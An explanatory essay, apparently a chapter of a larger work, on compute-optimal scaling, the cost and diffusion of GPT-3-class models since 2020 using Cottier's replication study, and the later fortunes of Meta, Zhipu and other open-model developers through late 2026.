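*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the result as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. OPT-175B had 300 ÷ 175, or 1.7. Putting D = 20N into the usual formula for training compute gives the size Meta should have chosen for the same budget:

C = 6ND = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(3.15 × 10^23 ÷ 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters

D = 20 × 51 billion ≈ 1 trillion tokens

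Meta's collection of 180 billion tokens was too small to train that model. Meta would have needed more than five times as much text, or to repeat the text it had many more times. Keeping 175 billion parameters would have required 3.5 trillion tokens and about twelve times the compute. TII did something close to this with Falcon-180B, which it trained on 19.4 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind tested the theory by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about the same compute as for Gopher, which was four times as large. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave less weight to tests where this overlap was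 a concern.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared only one pair of large models and extrapolated everything else from smaller ones. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on a partial reconstruction of the earlier paper's data, disputes the confidence intervals given for the formula. One of these, 0.454 to 0.455, is remarkably narrow. But the earlier paper's practical advice does not depend on that much precision, and it fits what happened next.

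The table lists training compute, calculated as 6ND, and MMLU scores with five examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not test OPT-175B on MMLU.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60.0 |
| OPT-175B | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | – |
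| BLOOM | 176 | 366 | 2.1 | 3.9 × 10^23 | about 32 |
| GLM-130B | 130 | 400 | 3.1 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 44.8 |
| PaLM | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 69.3 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 | 1,000 | 77 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 | 1,400 | 21 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 63.4 |
| Falcon-180B | 180 | 3,500 | 19 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 70.6 |

Gopher is an exception. It had the fewest tokens per parameter of all the models, yet it scored 16 points higher than GPT-3 with only about 1.6 times the compute. *LLaMA* suggests that DeepMind's large collection of books was the reason, which would mean that the kind of text mattered as well as the amount.

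### LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 by three points on MMLU and did better on five of the seven common-sense tests both were scored on. Training it took a quarter of GPT-3's compute by the 6ND formula. Its weights take up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a researcher could run it on a single V100, whereas OPT-175B needed at least a full server.

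LLaMA-65B did better than PaLM on most of the common-sense tests, with about an eighth of the parameters, though it trailed by six points on MMLU. Meta trained LLaMA-65B in 1.02 million GPU-hours, slightly less than the 1.08 million BigScience used for BLOOM on the same type of GPU. LLaMA-65B scored 63 per cent on MMLU, compared with about 32 for BLOOM. Some of the difference is due to language, since MMLU is in English and BigScience trained BLOOM on 46 languages.

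Meta deliberately trained its smaller LLaMA models on more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model afterwards. At that ratio, the compute used for LLaMA-13B would have trained a model of about 25 billion parameters on 510 billion tokens. Such a model would probably have been slightly better, but it would have needed nearly twice as much computation for every answer. Meta found that even the 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

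Developers of open models now had few reasons left to aim for 100 billion parameters, because a smaller model could beat GPT-3 and far more people had the hardware to run it or train it further. In December 2023, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite*, a later and shorter version of the HELM benchmark, tested open models from Meta, Mistral, TII and 01.AI. None of the dense ones had more than 70 billion parameters, and the benchmark no longer included OPT-175B, BLOOM or GLM-130B.

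Some developers kept building models with more than 100 billion parameters, and three Chinese and Emirati models of this size came out in the last four months of 2023. TII had begun training the Falcon models before LLaMA appeared, but Almazrouei and colleagues conceded that Falcon-180B's size made it harder to deploy. When training began, they did not know how much usable text they would have, and they had decided not to repeat any. They recommended training future large models on 10 to 15 trillion tokens. From 2024, developers again released open models with more than 100 billion parameters, by then trained on far more text.

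Open models still trailed OpenAI's after LLaMA's release. LLaMA-65B scored 68.9 per cent on MMLU after brief instruction tuning, while OpenAI's code-davinci-002, already available through the API in 2022, had scored 77.4 per cent.

### Training compute at each release

The next table compares each released dense model with the closed model that, as far as outsiders could tell, had the most training compute when the released model's weights became available. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, so the table uses a common outside estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

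| Released model | Weights available | Training compute (FLOP) | Closed model | How many times as much compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 3.2 × 10^23 | PaLM | 8 |
| YaLM-100B | June 2022 | 1.8 × 10^23 | PaLM | 14 |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10^23 | PaLM | 6.5 |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 3.1 × 10^23 | PaLM | 8 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | GPT-4 | about 5.5 |
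| FLM-101B | September 2023 | 5.2 × 10^22 | GPT-4 | about 400 |

Almazrouei and colleagues cite a lower figure for GPT-4, "allegedly" four to five times Falcon-180B's compute. Even by that estimate, the largest closed model used at least four times as much compute as any of these models. Meta's OPT-175B also used about as much compute as GPT-3, which had led in 2020, but came two years later.

Almazrouei and colleagues estimated that open models were about 18 months behind closed ones in compute and that the gap was not widening. Falcon-180B fits this estimate, since it used one and a half times as much compute as PaLM and came out 17 months later. But no other released model of the period came near that scale. Among the other released dense models above 100 billion parameters, BLOOM used the most compute, less than a sixth of PaLM's. Whether open developers were keeping up in 2023 therefore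 depended largely on funding from one government.

### Falcon-180B and the best closed models

TII claimed that Falcon-180B was one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. On a set of tasks similar to those OpenAI had used for GPT-3, Falcon-180B averaged 77.1 and PaLM 2 Large averaged 77.5. Falcon-180B was well behind on two tests, one of reading and one of logical inference, and slightly ahead on several others. TII took the PaLM 2 scores from Google's paper instead of running the model itself.

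The comparison with OpenAI's models was less favorable. The GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scores below come from OpenAI. The programming test is HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Falcon-180B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (story endings) | 85.5 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.0 | 70.6 | 86.5 |
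| HumanEval (programming) | 48.1 | 35.4 | 67.0 |

Falcon-180B came close to GPT-4 only at working out what pronouns refer to. It matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on exam questions but was clearly worse than it at programming. Code made up only 3 per cent of Falcon-180B's training text, and TII later recommended using much more.

Falcon-180B's claim to be the best open model was stronger, but its lead was small for the compute it used. Meta's Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model released in July 2023, scored 68.9 on MMLU. Its 2 trillion training tokens imply about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Falcon-180B scored 1.7 points higher but used 4.5 times as much compute. Much of its larger lead on OpenBookQA, 76.4 to 60.2, comes from the prompt. TII listed the possible answers for Falcon-180B and took Llama 2's score from Meta. Without the list, Falcon-180B scored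 at most 48.8 in TII's experiments with no examples in the prompt.

Independent checks on Falcon-180B are scarce, perhaps because so few people could run it. Stanford CRFM's HELM Lite included Falcon-40B but not Falcon-180B. The claim that Falcon-180B ranked third is plausible on the tests TII chose, but those tests left out much of what people used chatbots for. GPT-4 was clearly first. According to Epoch AI, whose index combines many benchmarks, it led all other models for about a year from March 2023.

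## How many organisations could train a GPT-3-class model in 2022

By the end of August 2022, at least twelve companies or partnerships had trained a GPT-3-class model. Ben Cottier searched for all such models in his study for Rethink Priorities and found 13: GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM, GLM-130B, Megatron-Turing NLG, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, HyperCLOVA, Yuan 1.0, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's PaLM and LaMDA-PT (137 billion parameters). He missed Yandex's YaLM-100B, which also passes his threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The 14 models came from seven countries.

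The count could be off by one or two. One database puts HyperCLOVA's training compute at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold, but the 204 billion parameters and 560 billion tokens that Naver announced imply 6.9 × 10^23. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model would also belong on the list if the company trained it on more than about 320 billion tokens.

Many more organisations could have paid for the computing. Cottier guessed that they included thousands of companies and most governments, and he tried to work out what else they would have needed.

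### How Cottier made his estimates

Cottier studied nine models in detail, seven of them GPT-3-class and two clearly weaker. He spent about 500 hours on the research, most of it between April and August 2022. He read what the developers had published and interviewed or emailed about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

Developers rarely published their costs, so most of Cottier's figures are estimates. For each, he gave a range that he was 90 per cent confident contained the true value, and the top is often about ten times the bottom. He warned that he was generalising from a few cases in one narrow field, and that the manager who reviewed the whole study was not an expert on the subject. He added on the cover sheet of his database that the data was incomplete and that better sources might exist for some of it.

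### What GPT-3 and OPT-175B cost

Cottier's main comparison is between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate it. His 90 per cent ranges are in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
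| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

He counted the core teams from the papers' contribution lists, including everyone who helped train the model or run its main tests. That is probably why he counted 11 people for OPT-175B, while Meta's Susan Zhang spoke of five engineers.

For the second row, Cottier assumed that a project uses about three times as much computing as its final run, with a range of two to five, based on his own judgement and one expert's opinion. BLOOM fits this well, since its final run took 1.08 million of the 3.46 million GPU-hours that BigScience used. Because Cottier applied the same multiplier to OpenAI and Meta, the fall from $49 million to $6 million reflects only the cheaper final run and is not evidence that Meta needed less trial and error.

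The earlier essay *Are we in an AI overhang?* mentions an estimate of $5 million for GPT-3's computing, the bottom of Cottier's range, and guesses that labour cost another $10 million. In his work for Rethink Priorities, Cottier instead estimated that an average GPT-3-class project spent $1.7 million on salaries and 16 times as much on computing. He counted only the core team's pay during the project, leaving out benefits and the cost of recruiting people with rare skills. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 cost even less, at about $660,000.

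### Why the final run became seven times cheaper

OpenAI and Meta trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens, so the saving did not come from doing less work. Chip counts and running times show roughly where it did come from. GPT-3 took 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, or 3.55 million GPU-hours. For OPT-175B, Cottier counted 33 days of training, which on 1,024 A100s is 0.81 million GPU-hours. His estimates then imply these prices:

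$12 million ÷ 3.55 million ≈ $3.40 per GPU-hour

$1.7 million ÷ 0.81 million ≈ $2.10 per GPU-hour

Meta therefore needed 4.4 times fewer GPU-hours and paid about 1.6 times less for each, which together make a factor of seven.

The 33 days exclude interruptions. Meta's twelfth run occupied 992 GPUs for 56 days, which comes to $2.8 million at $2.10 per GPU-hour, more than the top of Cottier's range. Some of that time may count as trials and failures, but an organisation budgeting for a first attempt would have been wise to use the $2.8 million figure.

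Cottier mainly credited better processors. An A100 can do 2.5 times as many operations per second as a V100 and can have more than twice the memory, so he estimated a total gain of up to six times. The memory probably matters less than this suggests. OpenAI used over a hundred times as many V100s as it needed to hold the model, so memory can't have determined how many it bought or rented.

In a later comment, Cottier added a reason he thought he should have included. Going by published figures, Meta's chips worked at 47 per cent of their peak speed and OpenAI's at 21 per cent. Meta's figure seems to include operations its software repeated to save memory. Without them it is about 35 per cent, which is still a large improvement. This improvement and the faster chip together explain almost all of the drop in GPU-hours.

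Shared code and published methods contributed to that improvement. Meta used Nvidia's Megatron-LM code to divide its model among GPUs. OpenAI had also published GPT-3's settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. Cottier estimated that this reduced the total computing needed to replicate the model by about 8 per cent, with a range of 1 to 20 per cent. Meta's engineers moved towards OpenAI's settings after several failed starts with their own.

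DeepMind's research on model size, published in March 2022, made a further saving possible. Cottier took the formula for the loss that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted and looked for the cheapest model that would predict text as well as GPT-3:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
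| Cheapest equivalent | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1.05 × 10^23 |

Both rows add up to 0.31, but the smaller model needs a third of the compute. Cottier thought the final training run would cost about $290,000 on an organisation's own chips, or about $1 million on rented ones. He did not spend long on this estimate, and models with the same loss can still perform differently on particular tasks. But LLaMA-13B soon supported the estimate by beating GPT-3 on most shared tests with even less compute.

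### Trading money for skill

An inexperienced team wastes computing time, so it needs a larger budget. Cottier estimated how much larger with a simple formula:

budget = K × Q × P × D ÷ U

Q is the number of operations in the final run, and P is the list price of an operation on a rented chip working at peak speed. For GPT-3 on A100s, Q × P comes to about $816,000. The other three quantities vary with the team. K is the project's total computing divided by that of the final run, D is the fraction of the list price that the team pays, and U is the fraction of peak speed that its chips reach. Putting in Cottier's examples gives these budgets:

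| Team | K | D | U | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own chips | 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | $1.0 million |
| Start-up with four engineers who each have a year's experience | 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | $8.6 million |

Cottier rounded these figures up. He concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with a budget of about $2 million (range $0.5–5 million). He was more than 80 per cent confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI could have done so, and gave Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Baidu a chance of more than 10 per cent. He also concluded that with about $10 million (range $3–30 million), four people could have done it if they had a combined two years of full-time experience training models of at least a billion parameters.

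Some of the apparent effect of skill on cost comes from owning chips. The four people pay 63 per cent of the list price because they rent their chips for a year, while Cottier assumed that owning chips cuts the price to 30 per cent. At the laboratory's price, the same four people's budget would fall from $8.6 million to $4.1 million with no change in their skill.

The formula may also underestimate the cost for inexperienced teams. Averaged over the whole run, BigScience reached 32 per cent of the A100's peak speed, Meta 21 per cent and Yandex 13 per cent. All three had far more than four people, but only BigScience reached the 30 per cent that Cottier assumed for his small team. At Yandex's speed, the small team would have needed about $20 million. That is within his range, and he was only 70 per cent confident that the model was accurate to within a factor of two.

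The people also needed the right experience. About 40 per cent of core team members were engineers who worked on tasks such as splitting a model across processors. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that universities struggled most with hiring such engineers, because the work needs different expertise from a doctoral student's and does little for an academic career. Tsinghua's GLM-130B team needed outside help with this engineering.

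### Twenty-three months from GPT-3 to OPT-175B

Meta published OPT-175B 23 months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Cottier counted OPT-175B as the first publicly reported success by a group trying to replicate GPT-3.

The 23-month delay is a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to replicate. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication, but kept it private for a year. Most developers had little reason to make a copy, since a larger model or one in another language would attract more attention and be easier to publish as research. Cottier knew of only two groups that had set out to replicate GPT-3, Meta and the volunteers at EleutherAI. Meta finished training its model in January 2022 and spent the last four months of the delay testing it and preparing its release.

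Cottier later wrote that if he were starting again, he would probably not count OPT-175B as a successful replication. In that case, the first convincing match from a developer that shared its weights might be LLaMA in February 2023, which would make the delay about 33 months. But OPT-175B performed as well as the 2020 version of GPT-3 in independent tests, so 23 months is still a reasonable figure for that version.

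### What sped up the spread

Cottier thought limited access to computing power had held developers back most, followed by a shortage of experienced people. Among the things that helped, he ranked publicity about GPT-3 first, then free computing power from sponsors, then shared software.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* shows that Google had trained the language model Meena with about 10^23 FLOP before OpenAI announced GPT-3. According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind were not convinced that much larger language models would be worth the money. He estimated that GPT-3 brought their work forward by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. The evidence for this is thin. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", while Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive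 as engineering but not surprising.

GPT-3 drew attention more through OpenAI's API than through its paper. OpenAI had deliberately written a dull paper, and for six weeks after its release hardly anyone searched for GPT-3 on Google. Interest rose sharply in July 2020, when people with access to the API began posting examples of the model writing code. OpenAI used the API to keep control of the model, but these examples showed competitors that a similar one was worth building.

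Groups that could not buy enough computing power relied on sponsors. France supplied it for BigScience, Zhipu AI paid for it for GLM-130B, and the American cloud company CoreWeave let EleutherAI use its GPUs for free. CoreWeave was just starting out and wanted to test its hardware and learn what customers training large models would need.

Cottier used the term "diffusion cascade" for the way that shared pieces of work help others to reproduce a model whose owner keeps the weights private. The history of the released models contains a good example:

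1. OpenAI published GPT-3's design and settings.
2. EleutherAI copied many of these settings for its own model and, separately, assembled and published the Pile.
3. Nvidia published methods and code for training models of this size.
4. Meta used parts of the Pile and Nvidia's code for OPT-175B, and Tsinghua took GLM-130B's English text from the Pile.

None of the developers in this sequence needed GPT-3's weights. Cottier judged from a few cases that open software had contributed most to such cascades, followed by the details accumulated in research papers, and then by smaller open models and datasets. He guessed that open training code for GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI two months but Meta only two weeks, because Meta had more people who could write such code.

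A developer can slow the spread of similar models by delaying publication. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

### GPT-NeoX-20B stops short

EleutherAI was founded to replicate GPT-3, according to Sid Black, who did the most work on its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI released the 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022. Training it took about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, just below Cottier's threshold and less than a third of GPT-3's compute.

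The group had spent almost nothing. Its members were unpaid, most worked part-time, and two of them did most of the work. Each of their GPUs did 117 trillion useful operations per second, slightly more than Meta's. Stella Biderman, another main contributor, said the group had already trained several smaller models, including one with 6 billion parameters, but could not afford much testing and "probably got a bit lucky".

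Black blamed the shortfall on a lack of computing power. He told Cottier that with more GPUs from CoreWeave the group probably could have replicated GPT-3. But when he read a draft of the study, he put the chance that the group had the necessary skills at 40 to 50 per cent. Cottier thought even that was too confident, because larger models bring problems that nobody on the team had faced. He also mentioned a worldwide chip shortage, which limited what CoreWeave could offer.

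Another explanation is that EleutherAI chose not to compete to build the largest models. The largest model in its next major family, Pythia, released in 2023, had 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI designed Pythia to help researchers study how models change during training, and many small models are more useful for that than one huge one.

The shortage of GPUs fits the earlier period. The person closest to the work says EleutherAI had too few GPUs when it trained its 20-billion-parameter model in 2022, and a choice made later cannot explain that model's size. The choice does fit the period after that, because by December 2022 Cottier thought EleutherAI could match GPT-3 with a smaller model if it collected about a trillion tokens, and it did not try. Outsiders could by then get OPT-175B and BLOOM, which Biderman had contributed to, so a third model of the same kind would have achieved much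 less than the first.

### Whether anyone had done it alone

Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had developed a GPT-3-class model alone in the two years after GPT-3. He thought every known model had involved a company that did AI research and had more than $10 million in capital.

The models of 2022 support Cottier's claim, but two of them do so only because he counted partnerships as involving a company. BigScience qualifies because Hugging Face, which had raised $40 million, led the work, and GLM-130B qualifies because Zhipu AI paid for the final run. Cottier could not find out how much capital Zhipu had, so he assumed that a company able to pay for the computing must have more than $10 million. This inference is weak, because at a dollar per GPU-hour the run cost only about $1.1 million.

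In 2023 two models came closer to breaking the pattern. BAAI and its academic partners trained FLM-101B without a large company, but used only about half the compute needed to pass Cottier's threshold. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute passed it easily with Falcon-180B, though it is debatable whether the institute did so alone, since it relied on Amazon's GPUs and LightOn's engineers. Cottier had suggested that governments would rather sponsor teams that already had the skills than build their own, but Abu Dhabi did some of both.

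No university or volunteer group seems to have trained a GPT-3-class model in either year without a company or a government paying for the computing. The evidence best supports this narrower version of Cottier's claim.

### Running, repeating and leading

People who concluded from the released models that anyone could now build advanced AI often confused three abilities that differed greatly in cost.

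| Ability | What it took in 2022 | What released weights contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Running an existing model | A large server and someone able to set it up | The model itself |
| Repeating a two-year-old model | About $2–10 million in computing and an experienced team | A standard to test against |
| Training at the frontier | At least eight times GPT-3's compute, and the research to use it well | Very little |

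Releasing a model's weights directly spreads only the ability to run and modify it. Even by Cottier's cautious estimate, this gave hundreds to thousands of people an ability that previously only the dozen or so developers of such models had.

Released weights are less useful to a developer who wants to train a similar model from scratch. They show that a design works, but the developer still has to start training from random values, and the training code, settings and logbook help more with that. Meta and BigScience released such material alongside their weights, which is one reason people overestimate how much the weights themselves helped.

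The releases made hardly any difference to the leading developers. Google and DeepMind had trained better models before OPT-175B came out and had their own software. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that training code published a year or more after a model would speed up the leading developers by no more than a month. These developers' training costs were also rising. At OPT-175B's price per operation, PaLM's final run would have cost about $14 million, and GPT-4's about $113 million, using the common outside estimate of its compute. In his later comment, Cottier had thought it plausible that even the biggest developers would be unwilling to spend $100 million on a final run as soon as 2030.

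### How Cottier's forecasts turned out

In all nine of Cottier's case studies, the developers had published the model's design and settings. But he was 70 per cent confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed about their language models than they had been in the previous three years. He expected them to protect their technical lead and commercial secrets, and to worry about misuse and regulation. He was soon proved right when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method in March 2023 and Google did not disclose the size of PaLM 2 two months later.

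He was less sure about Google by itself, because it had released some models and withheld others. He gave a 65 per cent chance that it would release fewer of its best language models in future. This also came true. Google has since released the weights of its smaller Gemma models but not those of Gemini, its strongest line. OpenAI has released the weights only of models weaker than its best.

He also expected other developers to keep releasing models in reaction to this secrecy for at least five years, until late 2027. That required at least one developer that wanted to share its models and could match the best results within a year, which he thought 70 per cent likely. At first nobody matched them that quickly. Meta's Llama 3.1, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 on a broad range of tests, came out in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek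 released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming four months after OpenAI first showed o1.

The releases have continued, as Cottier predicted, though not always for the reason he gave. Meta and BigScience were reacting to closed models in 2022, but later developers also released free weights to win customers and weaken competitors, motives they could have had regardless of how open the leading laboratories were. Cottier thought it more than 50 per cent likely that such releases would become much rarer after the five years, either because the leaders would be too far ahead to copy or because even developers who favoured sharing would consider it too dangerous.

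## What the organisations behind the wave did next

Of the seven groups that released a model of over 100 billion parameters between 2021 and 2023, Google was at the frontier in late 2026, and Meta and Zhipu AI, the company behind GLM-130B, were not far behind. The other four had disbanded, turned to smaller models, or trained large ones that attracted little attention.

The table lists BAAI and Zhipu separately. It also includes Huawei with Peng Cheng Laboratory, and Nvidia, which shaped the wave without releasing a model of this size. The last column is only a rough guide, because nobody has tested all these organisations' models side by side.

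| Organisation | Release in 2021–2023 | Largest or best model since | Open weights? | Distance from the frontier in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Switch-C | Gemini 4 | No | At the frontier |
| Meta | OPT-175B, Galactica, a sparse model | Muse Wonder Full | No, but those of the weaker Muse Spark Open are | Close in October, further by November |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), with Tsinghua | GLM-130B | GLM-5.3 | Yes | 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity |
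| BigScience | BLOOM | None | – | Disbanded |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Falcon-180B | Falcon-H1, 34 billion parameters | Yes | Far behind |
| Yandex | YaLM-100B | YandexGPT 5 and its successors | Small versions only | Far behind |
| Inspur | Yuan 2.0-102B | Yuan 3.0 Ultra, about 1 trillion (sparse) | Yes | No good estimate |
| BAAI | CPM-2, FLM-101B | Tele-FLM-1T, 1 trillion, with China Telecom | Yes | Far behind |
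| Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory | None | Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion (Huawei) | Yes | No good estimate |
| Nvidia | None | Nemotron 3 series | Yes | Behind Meta's best open model, according to Meta |

### Meta keeps its best models

For two years after OPT-175B, each of Meta's main language models was more capable than the last and easier to get. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers whose applications it approved, and Llama 2 that July under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released in July 2024, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 120 times as much as that of GPT-3 or OPT-175B.

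Meta's next generation of models, Llama 4, went badly. Meta released two of them in April 2025 but never released the largest, Behemoth, which it had announced at nearly 2 trillion parameters. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, recalls the controversy over Llama 4's test results. Meta had entered a popular public ranking with a version tuned for conversation, which was different from the one people could download.

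To regain its position, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and reorganised its laboratory under Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Several people who had spoken for the earlier models left. Joelle Pineau, who had presented OPT-175B, joined the Canadian company Cohere, and Yann LeCun, who had defended Galactica, founded his own company.

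The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Meta put it in its own apps and offered other companies only a "private preview via API to select partners" (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). It gave the weights to no one outside the company, a practice it had argued against in 2022. Meta had restricted weights before, giving those of OPT-175B only to approved researchers, so The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* is not quite right to describe Muse Spark as the company's first AI model without open weights.

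Meta has since returned to releasing weights, though not those of its best models. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled it from Muse, training the small model to imitate a larger one. On 12 October, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it sells through an API and subscriptions. Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang said that for security and performance reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology.

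Muse Spark Open has nearly five times as many parameters as OPT-175B but uses only 42 billion of them on each token, about a quarter as many. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits per parameter the weights would take up 1,632 gigabytes, so this must involve a compressed version. At 8 bits they would fit, and each new token would require the computers to read about 42 gigabytes:

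42 ÷ 1,200 gigabytes per second = 0.035 seconds, or about 29 tokens per second

This assumes that the two computers work one at a time. A dense model of the same size would generate one or two tokens per second on the same machines. In 2026, Meta's large open model was therefore more accessible to anyone who could afford the two computers than OPT-175B had been to many university departments.

The licence for Muse Spark Open is stricter than Glimmer's. Businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement before they sell access to the model, according to *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* (Financial Express). TII had put a similar restriction on Falcon-180B.

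In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder Full 56 points on its index of general ability, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* lists the cheaper Muse Wonder at 52. By November Artificial Analysis had Muse Wonder at 44 and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Muse Wonder hadn't changed, so its lower score suggests that the firm had made its index harder. The two months' scores therefore can't be compared directly, but Meta was clearly further from the lead in November than in October.

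Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) credits a "ground-up overhaul" begun fourteen months earlier, and says that Meta trained the models at Prometheus, a data centre with about a gigawatt of power. The 992 GPUs that trained OPT-175B drew about 0.4 megawatts at their rated maximum. Even if other equipment doubled that, Prometheus has over a thousand times as much power, though Meta does not say what share it used for training. Very little of what Meta had in 2022 carried over, apart from its income and its willingness to spend it on AI.

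### From GLM-130B to a stock-market listing

Researchers from Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group founded Zhipu AI in 2019. The company paid for GLM-130B's final training run in 2022 and later raised money from Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, and from funds belonging to several city governments.

Zhipu stopped publicly releasing its best models for a time, as Meta later did. In March 2023 it released ChatGLM-6B, which was small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, but it offered its flagship GLM-4 of January 2024 only as a service. It did not release another language model above 100 billion parameters until GLM-4.5 in July 2025, almost three years after GLM-130B.

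In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive American technology without a licence. The Commerce Department said that the company's research helped modernise the Chinese military, which Zhipu denied. The listing made it harder for Zhipu to buy advanced chips but did not stop it from training larger models. GLM-5, which came out in early 2026, has 744 billion parameters, of which it uses 40 billion per token, and *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives its training text as 28.5 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, the usual formula gives:

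6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 22 times as much as for GLM-130B. The figure excludes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training has become a larger part of the work. GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), has the same size and design as GLM-5.2. The company says that training it longer on realistic programming tasks raised the share of coding jobs the model completes by more than 50 per cent.

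Z.ai initially withheld GLM-5.3's weights because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, but had released them by October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, at the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Epoch also found that it could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Z.ai's only safeguard was the delay, although GLM-5.3 was far more dangerous than GLM-130B, a model barely better than GPT-3 whose developers had screened applicants.

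The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its results for the first half of the year, as 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, sets them out, show how expensive it was to keep up:

| First half of 2026 | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 |
| of which API and related services | 825 |
| Research and development | 2,131 |
| Net loss | 2,072 |

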